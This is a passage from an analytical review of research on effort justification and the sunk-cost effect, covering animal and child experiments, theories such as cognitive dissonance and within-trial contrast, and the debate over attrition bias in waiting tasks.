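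The bids on the unfinished storage box, however, suggest that value does not rise steadily with work. If it did, people who stopped early should have bid somewhere between people who had done nothing and people who had finished. That experiment had no group that did nothing, but those who stopped early bid 59 cents, which is much closer to the 48 cents that inspectors bid in the first experiment than to the finishers' $1.46.

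Most experiments on the IKEA effect compare one amount of work with none, so they can't show whether value rises steadily with effort or jumps once the object is finished. The evidence so far fits a jump at least as well as a steady rise, so the IKEA effect is only weak support for any rule that more effort means more added value. If one person assembles a bookcase in 40 minutes and another takes four hours over the same model, we can expect both to overrate their bookcases a little, but we have no good reason to expect the second person to overrate hers six times as much.

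The onlooker can be more confident about what the neighbours wanted before they started. Mochon and colleagues describe the effect as retrospective, and when they asked 51 people whether they would generally pay more for assembled products or for ones that needed assembly, 92 per cent chose assembled. If people don't foresee that building a bookcase will make them value it more, their willingness to do the work still indicates how much they wanted one. The exception is when they mainly wanted to build something, like some of the people who had just failed at maths.

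## Why paying might raise value: explanations tested on animals and children

An experiment that assigns effort can show that the effort raised something's value without showing how. Psychologists and biologists have proposed several mechanisms, four of which make predictions different enough to test against each other. Cognitive dissonance and self-perception depend on how people interpret their own behaviour. Within-trial contrast and state-dependent valuation are simpler processes that could also occur in birds and insects.

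### Four explanations

According to Festinger's dissonance theory, a woman who has climbed 270 stairs for an ordinary mug can't undo the climb, so she relieves her discomfort about it by deciding that the mug is nice. On the standard account, this happens only if she feels that she chose to climb and did so to get the mug. If she stubbed her toe on the way, the pain would give her nothing to justify. In some later versions of the theory, the discomfort comes from a threat to her view of herself as sensible.

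The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, proposed in 1967, holds that people can come to value what they worked for without feeling any discomfort. They often don't know why they did something, so they infer the reason from their own behaviour as an onlooker would, reasoning "I worked for it, so I must like it." According to Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, the theory implies that people's beliefs about their preferences change but the preferences themselves don't. Cushman objects that people who have chosen an object are also more likely to choose it again later. This evidence isn't decisive, since someone who believes she likes a mug may well choose it for that reason.

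The psychologist Thomas Zentall, in *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons* (2010), proposes within-trial contrast, in which a reward seems better because the moment before it was worse. In an invented example, an animal's state has a value of 0 at the start of each trial. One peck lowers it to −1, and twenty pecks lower it to −6. A light signalling food then raises it to +10, which is a rise of 11 after one peck and 16 after twenty. If the animal judges the light by the size of the rise, the light seems about 45 per cent better after twenty pecks, although the food is the same. The hardship need not be work, so a delay or a disappointment should have the same effect.

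A closely related explanation is state-dependent valuation, which the biologist Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues have studied in starlings. An animal remembers a reward as better if it was in need when it found it. If a pellet improves a hungry starling's condition by three points and a well-fed starling's by one, a bird that learns about red pellets when hungry and green pellets when fed will remember red as better, and may keep choosing red when it is no longer hungry. On this account, effort raises a reward's value to the extent that it leaves the animal hungrier, more tired or otherwise worse off.

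| Explanation | Does the effect need a free choice? | Does it need a self-image or language? | Will any unpleasant event before the reward do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes, on the standard account | Probably, since the person has to notice a conflict and justify herself | No, she must have gone through it for the reward |
| Self-perception | Yes, since forced work says little about liking | Yes | No, it must be something she did for the reward |
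| Within-trial contrast | No | No | Yes |
| State-dependent valuation | No | No | Only if it leaves the animal in a worse state |

Experiments on animals help test these explanations because few researchers think that animals such as pigeons need to justify their behaviour. These experiments also avoid selection effects, because the experimenter usually puts the same animal through both the hard and the easy condition.

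### Pigeons that pecked once or twenty times

Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, trained eight hungry pigeons to peck a white circle. On half the trials, a single peck replaced the circle with two colours, such as red and yellow. On the other half, 20 pecks brought up a different pair, such as green and blue. In each pair, pecking one colour brought grain six seconds later and pecking the other brought nothing. The birds learned within a few sessions which colours brought grain, then did another 20 sessions of 96 trials each.

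When tested with the two colours that had brought grain, the pigeons chose the one that had followed 20 pecks 69 per cent of the time. With only eight birds, the published figures imply a true average between about 58 and 80 per cent. Traditional learning theory predicts no preference, since both colours led to the same food after the same delay. When the choice was between the two colours that had never brought grain, the birds chose the one from the 20-peck trials 84 per cent of the time. Clement and colleagues suggest that some of the value of a rewarded colour transfers to the colour shown beside it.

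The birds' preference was about the same whether a test trial began with 20 pecks, one peck or none, which suggests they hadn't only learned which colour goes with how much pecking. They also didn't peck faster at the colour that followed hard work, so it doesn't seem that the work had simply excited them.

Time is a more serious rival explanation, since 20 pecks take longer than one. If one peck takes a second and 20 take ten, and the colour appears six seconds before the food, then 86 per cent of the total wait remains when the colour appears on an easy trial, but only 38 per cent on a hard one. The pigeons might prefer the colour on hard trials because it appears when most of the waiting is over. Zentall answers that when his laboratory equalised the length of the trials, pigeons still preferred the colour that followed the less attractive event.

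His laboratory also reported the effect with unpleasant events that involve no extra work, as contrast predicts. Pigeons chose a colour that had followed a six-second delay 66 per cent of the time over one that had followed no delay. They showed about the same preference for a colour that had followed the absence of food over one that had followed food. Friedrich and Zentall (2004), in *Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort*, used the food itself instead of coloured signals. Pigeons that initially preferred one of two feeders lost some of that preference when food from the other feeder took 30 pecks and food from their favourite took one. A second experiment, in which the effort was unconnected to the feeder, produced no similar shift.

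Other laboratories have struggled to repeat the original result. One group ran five close variations of the experiment, changing the number of pecks and the birds' experience, and found no reliable preference between the two rewarded colours. Zentall and a colleague replied that the birds might need 30 or more extra sessions, although the original pigeons had shown the effect after 20.

A second group then gave ten pigeons at least 31 sessions. Their birds chose the colours from the 20-peck trials 72 per cent of the time when a test trial began with one peck, but only 39 per cent when it began with 20. The birds seemed to favour whichever colour was not paired with the number of pecks they had just made, so it is hard to conclude that they valued either colour more. In a further experiment with 12 pigeons, more training strengthened this pattern but did not produce a general preference for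 the high-effort colour. Zentall suggests that 20 pecks may not have bothered these pigeons because they had worked for very infrequent rewards in earlier experiments. But the first group has since given pigeons at least 60 extra sessions and again found no significant preference.

The effect may appear only in pigeons with the right history, but a simpler explanation is that the result from eight birds was a fluke, or at least exaggerated. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, presents the finding without discussing the failures. He also says the pigeons saw one colour at a time in training, but Clement and colleagues had tried that version first and found no preference.

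### Rats, starlings and insects

There is also evidence for the effect in rats. Lydall, Gilmour and Dwyer (2010), in *Rats place greater value on rewards produced by high effort*, had rats work for sugar water and analysed how they licked it. Rats lick in bursts that tend to be longer for sweeter solutions, so their licking pattern gives some idea of how much they like the drink. By this measure, the rats valued the same sugar water more after high effort than after low effort.

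Licking is a better measure than a choice between colours because it is a response to the reward itself and doesn't require the animal to remember which signal went with how much work. Inzlicht and colleagues report that several laboratories have found similar effects of effort in rats, using either licking or lever-pressing. That makes the rat evidence stronger than the pigeon evidence, but it doesn't distinguish contrast from state-dependent valuation, because a rat that has just worked hard is in a worse state and has also just had a worse few moments.

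Kacelnik and two colleagues varied hunger instead of effort. They trained European starlings to peck a key that was one colour in sessions when the birds had eaten beforehand and another colour when they hadn't. In the tests, the starlings preferred the colour they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they had just eaten. Zentall counts hunger as one more unpleasant event before a reward. However, the hunger came before the session rather than within a trial, so the result fits state-dependent valuation more naturally. Inzlicht and colleagues cite similar findings in locusts. But twenty pecks or a six-second delay can hardly change how much a bird needs food, so if those pigeon results were solid, they would favour contrast.

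Even ants may show a similar effect. *Greater effort increases perceived value in an invertebrate* (2018) tested them with cues linked to food that took more or less work to get, and also measured the scent they deposit. Measuring scent helps because it doesn't require the ants to choose between cues.

Whatever the mechanism, the animal's preference can mislead an observer. Food did the starlings more good when they were hungry, so their memory of the hungry-day colour was accurate in a way. But when they chose between the two colours at the same level of hunger, both were equally good, and an observer who inferred from their choices that one colour gave better food would have been wrong.

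### The pigeon task with people

If contrast also works in people, they should respond to the pigeons' task as the pigeons did. Zentall and his colleagues had adults click on a blue square to bring up a pair of abstract shapes, one of which was correct. One pair took a single click and another took 20 to 30. When later asked to choose between the correct shapes from the two pairs, the adults picked the one that had taken more clicks 65 per cent of the time. The figure was almost the same when people had to press harder on a sensor instead of clicking more often.

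This design avoids a problem with most everyday examples of effort justification. A student may value an A in organic chemistry more than an A in golf because she worked harder for it, but the chemistry grade will also help her more when she applies to medical school. The shapes did not differ in usefulness, and the extra clicks did not suggest that something better would follow, as a demanding entrance test might.

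According to Zentall's 2021 review, most of the adults couldn't say why they picked the shape that took more clicks. This counts against the simplest form of self-perception, since someone who had reasoned "I worked for it, so I must like it" would probably say so. It is weaker evidence against dissonance, because people might reduce discomfort without noticing. But participants also had little to justify, because the experimenters set the number of clicks.

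Alessandri, Darcheville and Zentall gave children a similar task in 2008, with short cartoon clips as the reward. In Zentall's 2010 account, one pair of shapes appeared at once and the other after a six-second delay, and in 62 per cent of their choices the children picked the correct shape that had followed the delay. His 2021 review describes the same experiment as using mouse clicks. Waiting six seconds isn't effort, so if the earlier description is right, the experiment supports contrast but isn't evidence that children value things more because they worked for them.

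In *From Effort to Value*, Benozio and Diesendruck (2015) had four- and six-year-olds do a lot of work or a little to earn attractive or unattractive rewards, then let them give some to a child they didn't know. Six-year-olds who had worked hard kept more for themselves, whether or not the rewards were attractive. Four-year-olds who had worked hard for unattractive rewards tended to get rid of them.

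Dissonance explains only part of this. Older children who worked hard for an unattractive reward could have resolved the conflict by thinking better of the reward. But effort had the same effect when the reward was attractive and there was no conflict to resolve. Contrast does not easily explain the age difference, because a process shared with rats ought to be present in four-year-olds. Marsh and colleagues found a similar age difference with their foam monsters. Perhaps something that develops at around five adds to whatever younger children share with animals. Giving rewards away may also be a poor measure of value in four-year-olds, who may share for other reasons.

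Zentall thinks contrast may even explain the best-known dissonance experiment, published by Festinger and Carlsmith in 1959. They paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie, so they came to believe it. Zentall suggests instead that the task looked worse to people who had just received $20. Both theories predict the same ratings, so the experiment can't show which is right.

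### Whether inventing reasons can be useful

Dissonance and self-perception describe how people might talk themselves into liking what they worked for, but not why a mind would work that way. It looks like a bad design, because if climbing 270 stairs for a mug was a mistake, deciding that you love the mug is a second mistake.

Cushman argues that the habit can be useful because instincts, habits and social norms also guide people's actions, without going through any belief or desire. Natural selection, past rewards and cultural evolution have shaped these influences, so they generally push people towards what is good for them. An action can therefore contain information that the person's conscious reasoning lacks. If she asks what would have made the action sensible and adopts the answer, she can use that information in later planning. Cushman calls the invented reason a "useful fiction"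 because it is false as an explanation of what she did but often right about the world.

One of his examples is an infant who crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct, with no belief that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason for what it did, but the belief is true and will help it where the instinct doesn't operate.

Cushman describes this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that people carry out on themselves. In his notation,

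*P*(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *d*, *b*) × *P*(*d*, *b*).

The left side is the probability that someone has desires *d* and beliefs *b*, given that they took action *a*. It is proportional to how likely someone with those desires and beliefs would be to take that action, multiplied by how plausible those desires and beliefs were to begin with.

Suppose the woman at the top of the stairs initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she likes such mugs. She reckons she would climb 80 per cent of the time if she liked them and 20 per cent of the time if she didn't. Having climbed, she should raise the 30 per cent to 63. Now suppose an insistent experimenter stood beside her, raising the 20 per cent to 75. The same calculation gives 31 per cent, so the climb is almost no evidence that she likes them. Free choice should therefore matter if people infer their preferences from their own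 actions. Such an inference also can't easily explain the preference for shapes that took more clicks, since participants had no say in how often they clicked.

If Cushman is right, the value that effort adds is partly learned and not simply an error. For example, each woman in Aronson and Mills's severe condition found out that she was willing to read obscene passages aloud to get into the group. Most women in the mild condition would presumably have been willing too, but they never found out. If the women in the severe condition then rated the discussion more highly, some of the difference could reflect a real interest that the test had revealed to them. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because women who start out equally interested can still learn different amounts about their own interest.

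How much of the added value comes from this kind of learning depends on what led to the effort. A woman who climbs stairs because similar ones have led to good things before may have something to learn from her climb. She has nothing to learn from it if she climbs because she misread a sign, and Cushman expects people not to draw lessons from actions they can easily attribute to a mistake.

### Objections to Cushman's argument

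The journal published Cushman's article with replies from other researchers, many of whom doubted that invented reasons are right often enough. Altay and Mercier think these reasons serve to protect a person's reputation. They cite evidence that people feel less dissonance when they act in private, and that the standard experiments make beliefs less accurate, as when people decide that a boring task wasn't so boring. Sarnecka also sees a social benefit, because people who stick to their stated reasons are more predictable and so make better partners. On either view, the woman's higher opinion of the mug would be little evidence that it is worth having.

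D'Cruz grants that some invented reasons extract information but says that others are wishful thinking. A scientist who ignores sound criticism may tell herself that her ideas are too original for her colleagues to follow, and then plan her career around that belief. He argues that research is needed to find out whether inventing reasons helps on average. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) similarly holds that Cushman overreaches, and that the benefit depends on the domain. Effort for a prize in a laboratory seems an unpromising domain, since instinct and tradition have had little to do with tasks like climbing stairs to earn a mug.

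Berthelette and Kalbach question the part of Cushman's argument about habits. Someone who switches on the light out of habit already wants light and knows what the switch does, so she learns nothing new from having done it. Cushman had already answered in his article that people forget why they formed a habit, or never quite knew.

Dahl and Waltzer doubt that people rationalise much. Cushman cites an experiment in which participants were tricked into thinking they had unconsciously chosen, say, Greece over Thailand as a holiday destination. They then liked the "chosen" place more. Because they hadn't really chosen, an existing preference can't explain the change. But Dahl and Waltzer point out that the average rating rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale. They also dispute one of his examples of blind obedience to a norm, the Fijian women who avoid certain seafood while pregnant. Most of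 the women told interviewers they thought the seafood was risky.

The central idea is still possible after these replies. Actions can carry information about what is worth wanting, and a person who ignored that information would sometimes be worse off. But nobody has measured how much of the extra value people put on hard-won things comes from this information, and a rise as small as 0.08 points suggests it might not be much.

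### From animals back to people

The results with rats and starlings show that dissonance isn't needed for every effect of this kind. A rat can like sugar water more after working for it without believing that it acted foolishly, and the starlings did no extra work that needed justifying. Inzlicht and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that dissonance involves deliberate justification and is unlikely across so many species. The value that effort adds therefore need not depend on dissonance theory, which did badly in the 39-laboratory test.

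The same process may not explain why people like groups, boxes or mugs that required effort from them. The pigeons had nearly 2,000 more trials after learning their task, whereas the women who joined the discussion group took one embarrassing test. Contrast is also hard to reconcile with Gerard and Mathewson's experiment, in which stronger shocks raised ratings only among women who took them to get into the group.

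That experiment is old, however, and it measured people's opinion of a group, while the human experiments on contrast measured choices between meaningless shapes. Contrast may affect quick choices after many repetitions, and people's considered opinions may change for other reasons. A direct test would repeat Zentall's clicking task but have some participants click for an unrelated purpose just before the shapes appeared. If contrast is the cause, this group should prefer the shapes that followed more clicks as strongly as everyone else does. If people have to believe they worked for the shapes, their preference should disappear.

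## Persisting after a cost has been paid: laboratory tests and records of waiting

Past effort can keep people going without making them like the result any better, as when a reader finishes a boring novel. Most sunk-cost experiments measure only what people choose to do next, so even a large effect would show that people persist for some reason other than value, not that investing in something makes them value it more. An onlooker who infers value from persistence would then be misled.

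The experiments involve two kinds of choice. Someone with tickets to a play and a concert on the same evening has paid for both and only has to decide which to use. Psychologists call this a utilisation decision. Someone with a half-built boat faces a progress decision, because she has to put in more money or work to finish it and won't have a usable boat if she stops.

She also has less left to do than when she began. If a boat is worth €8,000 to her and costs €10,000 to build, she shouldn't start one, but once she has spent €9,000 she should finish it. So persisting with an unfinished project shows a sunk-cost effect only if she would turn down a new project that offered the same reward for the same remaining work.

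### Scenarios about money

In a well-known scenario from Arkes and Blumer, you have bought a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. You then learn that the trips are on the same weekend, and you can't sell or return either ticket. You have spent the money either way, so all that should matter is which trip you would enjoy more, yet the higher price makes people more likely to choose Michigan.

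Garland (1990) used scenarios about unfinished projects and found that people's willingness to put in more money rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But a project that has spent 90 per cent of its budget also sounds nearly finished, and people may simply like to finish things.

A 2015 meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes, all concerning money, found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect whose size depended on the kind of decision. When people chose between things they had already paid for, the effect weakened with time since the payment. Older adults showed it less than younger ones. Familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably reduce it. The effect can also fail to appear when people make real moves in a game. In an experiment by Friedman and colleagues (2007), people sailed to islands on a computer screen and dug for treasure, and most ignored what they had spent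 on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, gave 198 people seven classic scenarios and found that their answers correlated only weakly. If honouring sunk costs were a stable trait, the correlations would be stronger, because people who chose the Michigan trip would also tend to pour money into doomed projects. The set's reliability was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.7 researchers usually want, even though four of the scenarios were versions of one story about an aircraft company. Reliability was lower still when another 197 people answered a more varied set of 12 scenarios.

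This suggests that researchers have been studying several things under one name. Białek and Biesiada think the ski trip may mostly bring out a reluctance to waste money, while the aircraft story may bring out ideas about how a professional should behave. The effects in single scenarios can still be real, because a scenario can shift the average answer even if it doesn't affect the same people each time.

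### Scenarios about time and effort

Time and effort already spent might not affect people's choices as spent money does. Soman (2001) argued that people find it harder to account mentally for time than for money, and reported a weaker sunk-cost effect for time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated his main scenarios with 821 Americans after reviewers approved their plan.

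In one scenario, people had paid more for a theatre ticket than for a rock concert ticket, but preferred the concert. In the other, they were deciding whether to complete a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump for a competition, and learned that last year's winner had also built a rocket engine. Some had already put money or time into the rocket engine, and others had not. Finishing either design would take the same further resources.

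| Choice | Soman | Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the theatre after spending more money on that ticket | 61.7% | 48.2% |
| Went to the theatre after spending more time on that ticket | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Chose the rocket engine after spending money on it (and after spending none) | 55.1% (24.0%) | 31.0% (10.9%) |
| Chose the rocket engine after spending time on it (and after spending none) | 20.4% (19.0%) | 34.5% (7.1%) |

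In the replication, money still mattered more than time for the tickets, but time had at least as large an effect as money for the rocket engine. Soman had found no effect of time in the rocket engine scenario, though the difference between time and money in his data narrowly missed statistical significance. He also reported that teaching people to put a price on their time strengthened the effect of time, but a short lesson made no difference in the replication.

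The ticket scenario can't show whether time has any effect of its own, because everyone in it had spent unequal amounts on the two tickets. The rocket engine scenario gives better evidence because its comparison group had spent nothing. Together, the scenarios suggest that having already spent time makes people more likely to persist, at least with unfinished projects. But time is not the same as effort, and participants only imagined having worked on the engine.

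There is less evidence for effort. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) had people choose a product and then told them about a slightly better one. Those whose first choice had taken more mental work were more likely to stick with it. Otto (2010) failed to repeat the result in three attempts. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) list these studies, along with one by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), among a handful with conflicting findings. They suspect that the findings conflict because the studies used utilisation decisions. A person who switches to a better product still ends up with a product, whereas a person who abandons an unfinished project loses everything she put into it.

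### Arithmetic projects

Bogdanov and colleagues studied effort in progress decisions, first with 36 people in a laboratory and then with 89 online. Participants decided whether to take on each of a series of imaginary projects. A thermometer on the screen showed how hard the next arithmetic problem would be, and a percentage showed the project's chance of success (40, 50 or 60 per cent). If they accepted one, they had a few seconds to solve a problem such as 9 + 2 − 8 − 1, or a harder one such as 5 + 7 − 4 + 3.

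A third of the projects on offer needed only one problem. The rest needed a second, with a new difficulty and a new chance of success, and participants could continue or abandon the project. They believed the experimenters would pick five projects at random and pay a dollar for each one that had succeeded. Participants knew that success depended only on the stated chance, not on their answers.

People were much more willing to continue projects than to start them. For projects of average difficulty with an even chance of success, the published coefficients imply that a typical laboratory participant accepted about 75 per cent of new projects and continued about 93 per cent of part-finished ones. For a typical online participant, the figures were about 62 and 93 per cent.

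The difficulty of the first problem made no difference overall, but when the next problem was hard, people were more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. The coefficients imply that people in the laboratory continued 93 per cent of such projects after a hard first problem and 89 per cent after an easy one. The online figures were 93 and 86 per cent.

Bogdanov and colleagues read this as a sunk-cost effect that grows with the effort already spent, and they think it didn't show when the next problem was easy because people nearly always accept easy problems. But their coefficients suggest that acceptance of easy problems fell slightly, from about 96 per cent after an easy first problem to about 93 or 94 per cent after a hard one. A sunk-cost effect should have made people more likely to continue whether the next problem was easy or hard. People who have just managed a hard problem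 may mind another hard one less. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that success at one hard problem gave people confidence, but doubt it because participants got no feedback on their answers. The two levels of effort were also very close, since the harder problems took only 70 milliseconds longer in the laboratory and 2 milliseconds longer online.

That leaves the large gap between starting and continuing, which has two weaknesses that Bogdanov and colleagues do not raise when they discuss their study's limitations. The first is selection, because people could reach a second problem only in projects they had already accepted, whereas the figure for new projects includes every offer. The statistical model allows for differences in keenness between people, but not for changes in one person's keenness from moment to moment.

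Suppose a participant accepts 90 per cent of projects when she is alert and 60 per cent when she is bored, and is alert half the time. She accepts 75 per cent overall, and 60 per cent of the projects she accepts come from her alert moments. If her mood lasts until the second problem, she will continue 78 per cent of them even if past effort has no influence on her. For selection alone to raise the rate from 75 to 93 per cent, her willingness would have to vary much more, for example between 96 per cent for three-quarters of the session and 11 per cent for the rest. Selection therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

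The other, more serious weakness is that starting a project took more work on average than continuing one. Someone starting a project had to solve one problem and had a two-in-three chance of having to solve another, while someone continuing had to solve exactly one. Suppose a participant dislikes solving a problem as much as losing 4 points, and values an even chance of success at 6 points. Starting a project and seeing it through would mean solving 1⅔ problems on average, which is as bad for her as losing about 6.7 points, so she should turn it down. Once she is halfway through a project, finishing it is only as bad as losing 4 points, so she should continue. She would therefore make the same choices as the participants without giving any weight to the effort she had already spent.

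Comparing easy with hard earlier problems avoids this difficulty, because one problem remained in either case. That comparison showed no overall effect. Bogdanov and colleagues call their evidence compelling, but it doesn't clearly show whether past mental effort makes people persist at all. A clearer test would give everyone the first problem without asking whether they wanted to do it, and offer new projects that needed exactly one problem.

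### Mice, rats and people in a queue

The best-known evidence that animals honour sunk costs comes from experiments on waiting. Sweis and colleagues (2018) let mice and rats run round a circuit of four "restaurants", each with its own flavour of food. At each one, the pitch of a tone signalled how long the animal would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. The countdown began only when the animal moved from an offer zone into a wait zone. The animal could leave the wait zone at any time, but it then lost the food. People made similar choices about short videos that took time to download. All sessions had a time limit, so a long wait for one reward left less time for others.

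A rat that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay and a rat that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay both have 10 seconds left before they get the same food. Sweis and colleagues found that, when the remaining wait was the same, mice, rats and people were more likely to stay to the end if they had already waited longer. They concluded that all three species are sensitive to sunk costs.

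Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the same pattern would appear even if nobody cared about the past. Their example is an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. On some mornings she badly wants a coffee, and on others she only half wants one and soon leaves. Because of this attrition bias, the mornings on which she has already waited a long time are mostly those on which she badly wanted a coffee from the start, so she is also more likely to stay to the end.

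A simple calculation with 1,000 hypothetical waits, each divided into equal stages, shows how large the bias can be. In half of the waits, motivation is high and the person has a 10 per cent chance of quitting at each stage. In the other half, motivation is low and the chance is 50 per cent. These probabilities never change, so time already spent does not affect anyone's decision to quit.

| Stage | Waits still going on | With high motivation | With low motivation | Share that continue |
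|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 70% |
| 2 | 700 | 450 | 250 | 76% |
| 3 | 530 | 405 | 125 | 81% |

The share of waits that continue rises because the low-motivation waits end sooner. A researcher who saw only the last column might easily conclude that people find it harder to leave the longer they have waited.

The two explanations also differ in what an onlooker can infer from a long wait. About 85 per cent of the waits that last through all three stages are high-motivation ones, up from half at the start, so an onlooker who concludes that the person badly wanted the coffee will usually be right. If sunk costs were keeping people in the queue, that conclusion would often be wrong.

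Ott and colleagues then simulated an agent in the restaurant task. When it receives an offer of *O* seconds, its willingness to wait is

*W*₀ = *h* + noise,

where *h* is its usual limit for that food, 18 seconds in their simulation. It accepts if *W*₀ is greater than *O*. After that, its willingness drifts at random from one second to the next, and it quits if

*W*ₜ < *O* − *t*,

that is, if its current willingness falls below the time still left to wait. The rule refers to the time left and has no term that makes the agent stay because of time already spent. Over a million simulated trials, the agent was nevertheless more likely to stay after a longer wait, even when the time remaining was the same.

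This is partly because an agent that will usually wait up to 18 seconds accepts a 25-second offer only when it is unusually keen, but accepts a 15-second offer even when it is no keener than usual. With 10 seconds left, an agent that accepted the longer offer is therefore likely to be keener than one that accepted the shorter offer. The drift in willingness adds to this, because trials in which willingness falls tend to end early.

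### The reply

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Sweis, reply in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* that attrition doesn't produce the pattern even in the simulated agent. When they made the agent accept every offer, the link between long waits and high initial willingness weakened, but the sunk-cost pattern was just as strong. Across 36 combinations of settings for the two sources of noise, they also found no linear relation between the strength of that link and the size of the pattern. They conclude that attrition bias is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the pattern.

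However, their measure of attrition covers only the agent's willingness at the start of the wait. Ott and colleagues had argued that selection also happens during the wait, as willingness drifts, and this drift occurs even in an agent that accepts every offer. In the simulations by Redish and colleagues, the pattern depended mainly on how much willingness drifted, as one would expect if most of the pattern came from selection during the wait.

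Redish and colleagues attribute the pattern to the agent's threshold for quitting, which falls by one second for every second it waits, and its willingness to wait, which can drift upwards without limit. Since both depend on the time already spent waiting, they regard the agent as sensitive to sunk costs after all. But the falling threshold is the time left to wait, which any sensible agent takes into account.

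Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "sensitivity to sunk costs" means. Redish and colleagues define it as commitment that grows with time spent, and the agent meets that definition. Ott and colleagues ask whether time spent causes the agent to stay, and in their model it doesn't. To learn how past costs affect people, we need to answer the causal question.

The reply is stronger where it compares the agent with real animals. Redish and colleagues fitted the model to data from 208 mice and three groups of rats. When the model matched how much more the animals persisted after a long wait, it mispredicted how readily they quit at the beginning. This particular model is therefore too simple, but Ott and colleagues never offered it as a full account of the behaviour, and motivation that fluctuates in some other way might fit better.

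Two other findings in the reply are weaker evidence than they seem. The effect of time spent was largest when the animal had accepted a worse offer than it usually would. Redish and colleagues take this as a sign that the animal was reconsidering a mistake, but the simulated agent shows the same pattern. The effect was also smaller in rats that could predict the delay before they arrived. Those rats also chose more consistently, and attrition predicts a smaller effect when motivation varies less, because there is less to select on.

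Redish and colleagues also stress that time spent hesitating in the offer zone does not make mice, rats or people more likely to stay, although it uses up the session just as waiting does. If all lost time counted as a sunk cost, hesitating would make them more likely to stay. Redish and colleagues infer that time begins to count as a sunk cost only after the decision to wait. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* suggests that people become less open to new information once they have committed. Ott and colleagues reply that hesitation reflects many things, such as how hard the choice is, and need not be related to motivation.

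Ott and colleagues propose a test that could settle whether time already spent waiting makes an animal more willing to continue. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter replaces the remaining time with a new random one. If the animal judges the new offer afresh, the time it has already waited no longer indicates how good an offer it was willing to accept. In their simulations, the pattern of persisting more after a longer wait disappeared in an agent that ignored the past, but remained in an agent that grew more willing to wait the longer it had waited. The test assumes that the new offer replaces the old valuation completely. An animal that is hungrier that day would still be hungrier after the switch, so it might show the pattern for that reason alone.

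The same problem arises with effort, which is closer to this report's subject than waiting is. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* compared how often mice completed a series of lever presses according to how many presses they had already made and how many were left. Mice that have already pressed many times are again likely to be the ones that most wanted the food. Records like these can't separate the two explanations unless an experimenter decides who bears the cost, as Arkes and Blumer did when they randomly varied the price of theatre season tickets.

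### Why people honour past costs

The most familiar explanation is that people hate waste. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated Arkes's early test of this explanation with 659 people. Participants imagined that their company had spent $80,000 developing cloth for camping tents. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival started selling a tent that was lighter, cheaper and more durable. Participants could finish the tent or sell the cloth for $10,000. Some read that the cloth would be sold as scrap, and others that a roofer would use it to keep rain out of houses.

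The money was the same in both versions, but 70 per cent chose to finish the tent when the cloth would otherwise be scrapped, compared with 60 per cent when the roofer would use it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is decent evidence that dislike of waste makes people persist. It isn't the only reason, since most people wanted to finish the tent even when the cloth had a good use. A similar test about buying tax software found no reliable effect, but participants didn't see the supposedly wasteful purchase as more wasteful, so the result is weak evidence either way.

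Another explanation is based on how people experience losses. If they treat the money already spent as a loss, stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of recovering it. A further loss also hurts less when someone has already lost a lot. Suppose pain grows with the square root of the loss. Losing $80,000 then hurts 283 units and losing $90,000 hurts 300, so the last $10,000 adds only 17 units, whereas losing $10,000 hurts 100 units when nothing has been lost before. Someone who sees the company as $80,000 down will therefore find it easy to risk a little more.

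People may also persist to protect their reputation, because giving up looks like admitting a mistake. Participants who answer anonymously online have no audience to impress, although they may carry the habit over from ordinary life. Białek and Biesiada rewrote their scenarios so that the choice affected someone who had entrusted it to the participant. If anything, participants then honoured sunk costs less, but Białek and Biesiada think their measures are too unreliable to support a conclusion.

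*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) helps test these explanations. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola found that costs paid by someone else also affect people's choices. For example, a person might feel she ought to use an expensive ticket even though a friend bought it.

Olivola's result counts against any explanation that requires people to justify their own earlier decision, since they made none. It also counts against the simplest version of the loss explanation, because the money was never theirs, though someone may feel a friend's loss as their own. The result fits well with a dislike of waste, since an unused ticket is wasted whoever paid for it, and with the idea that people take a high price as a sign of quality. Concern for reputation could also explain it, if the recipient worries about seeming ungrateful. The result shows that sunk-cost effects don't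 depend on having paid oneself, but it leaves several possible causes.

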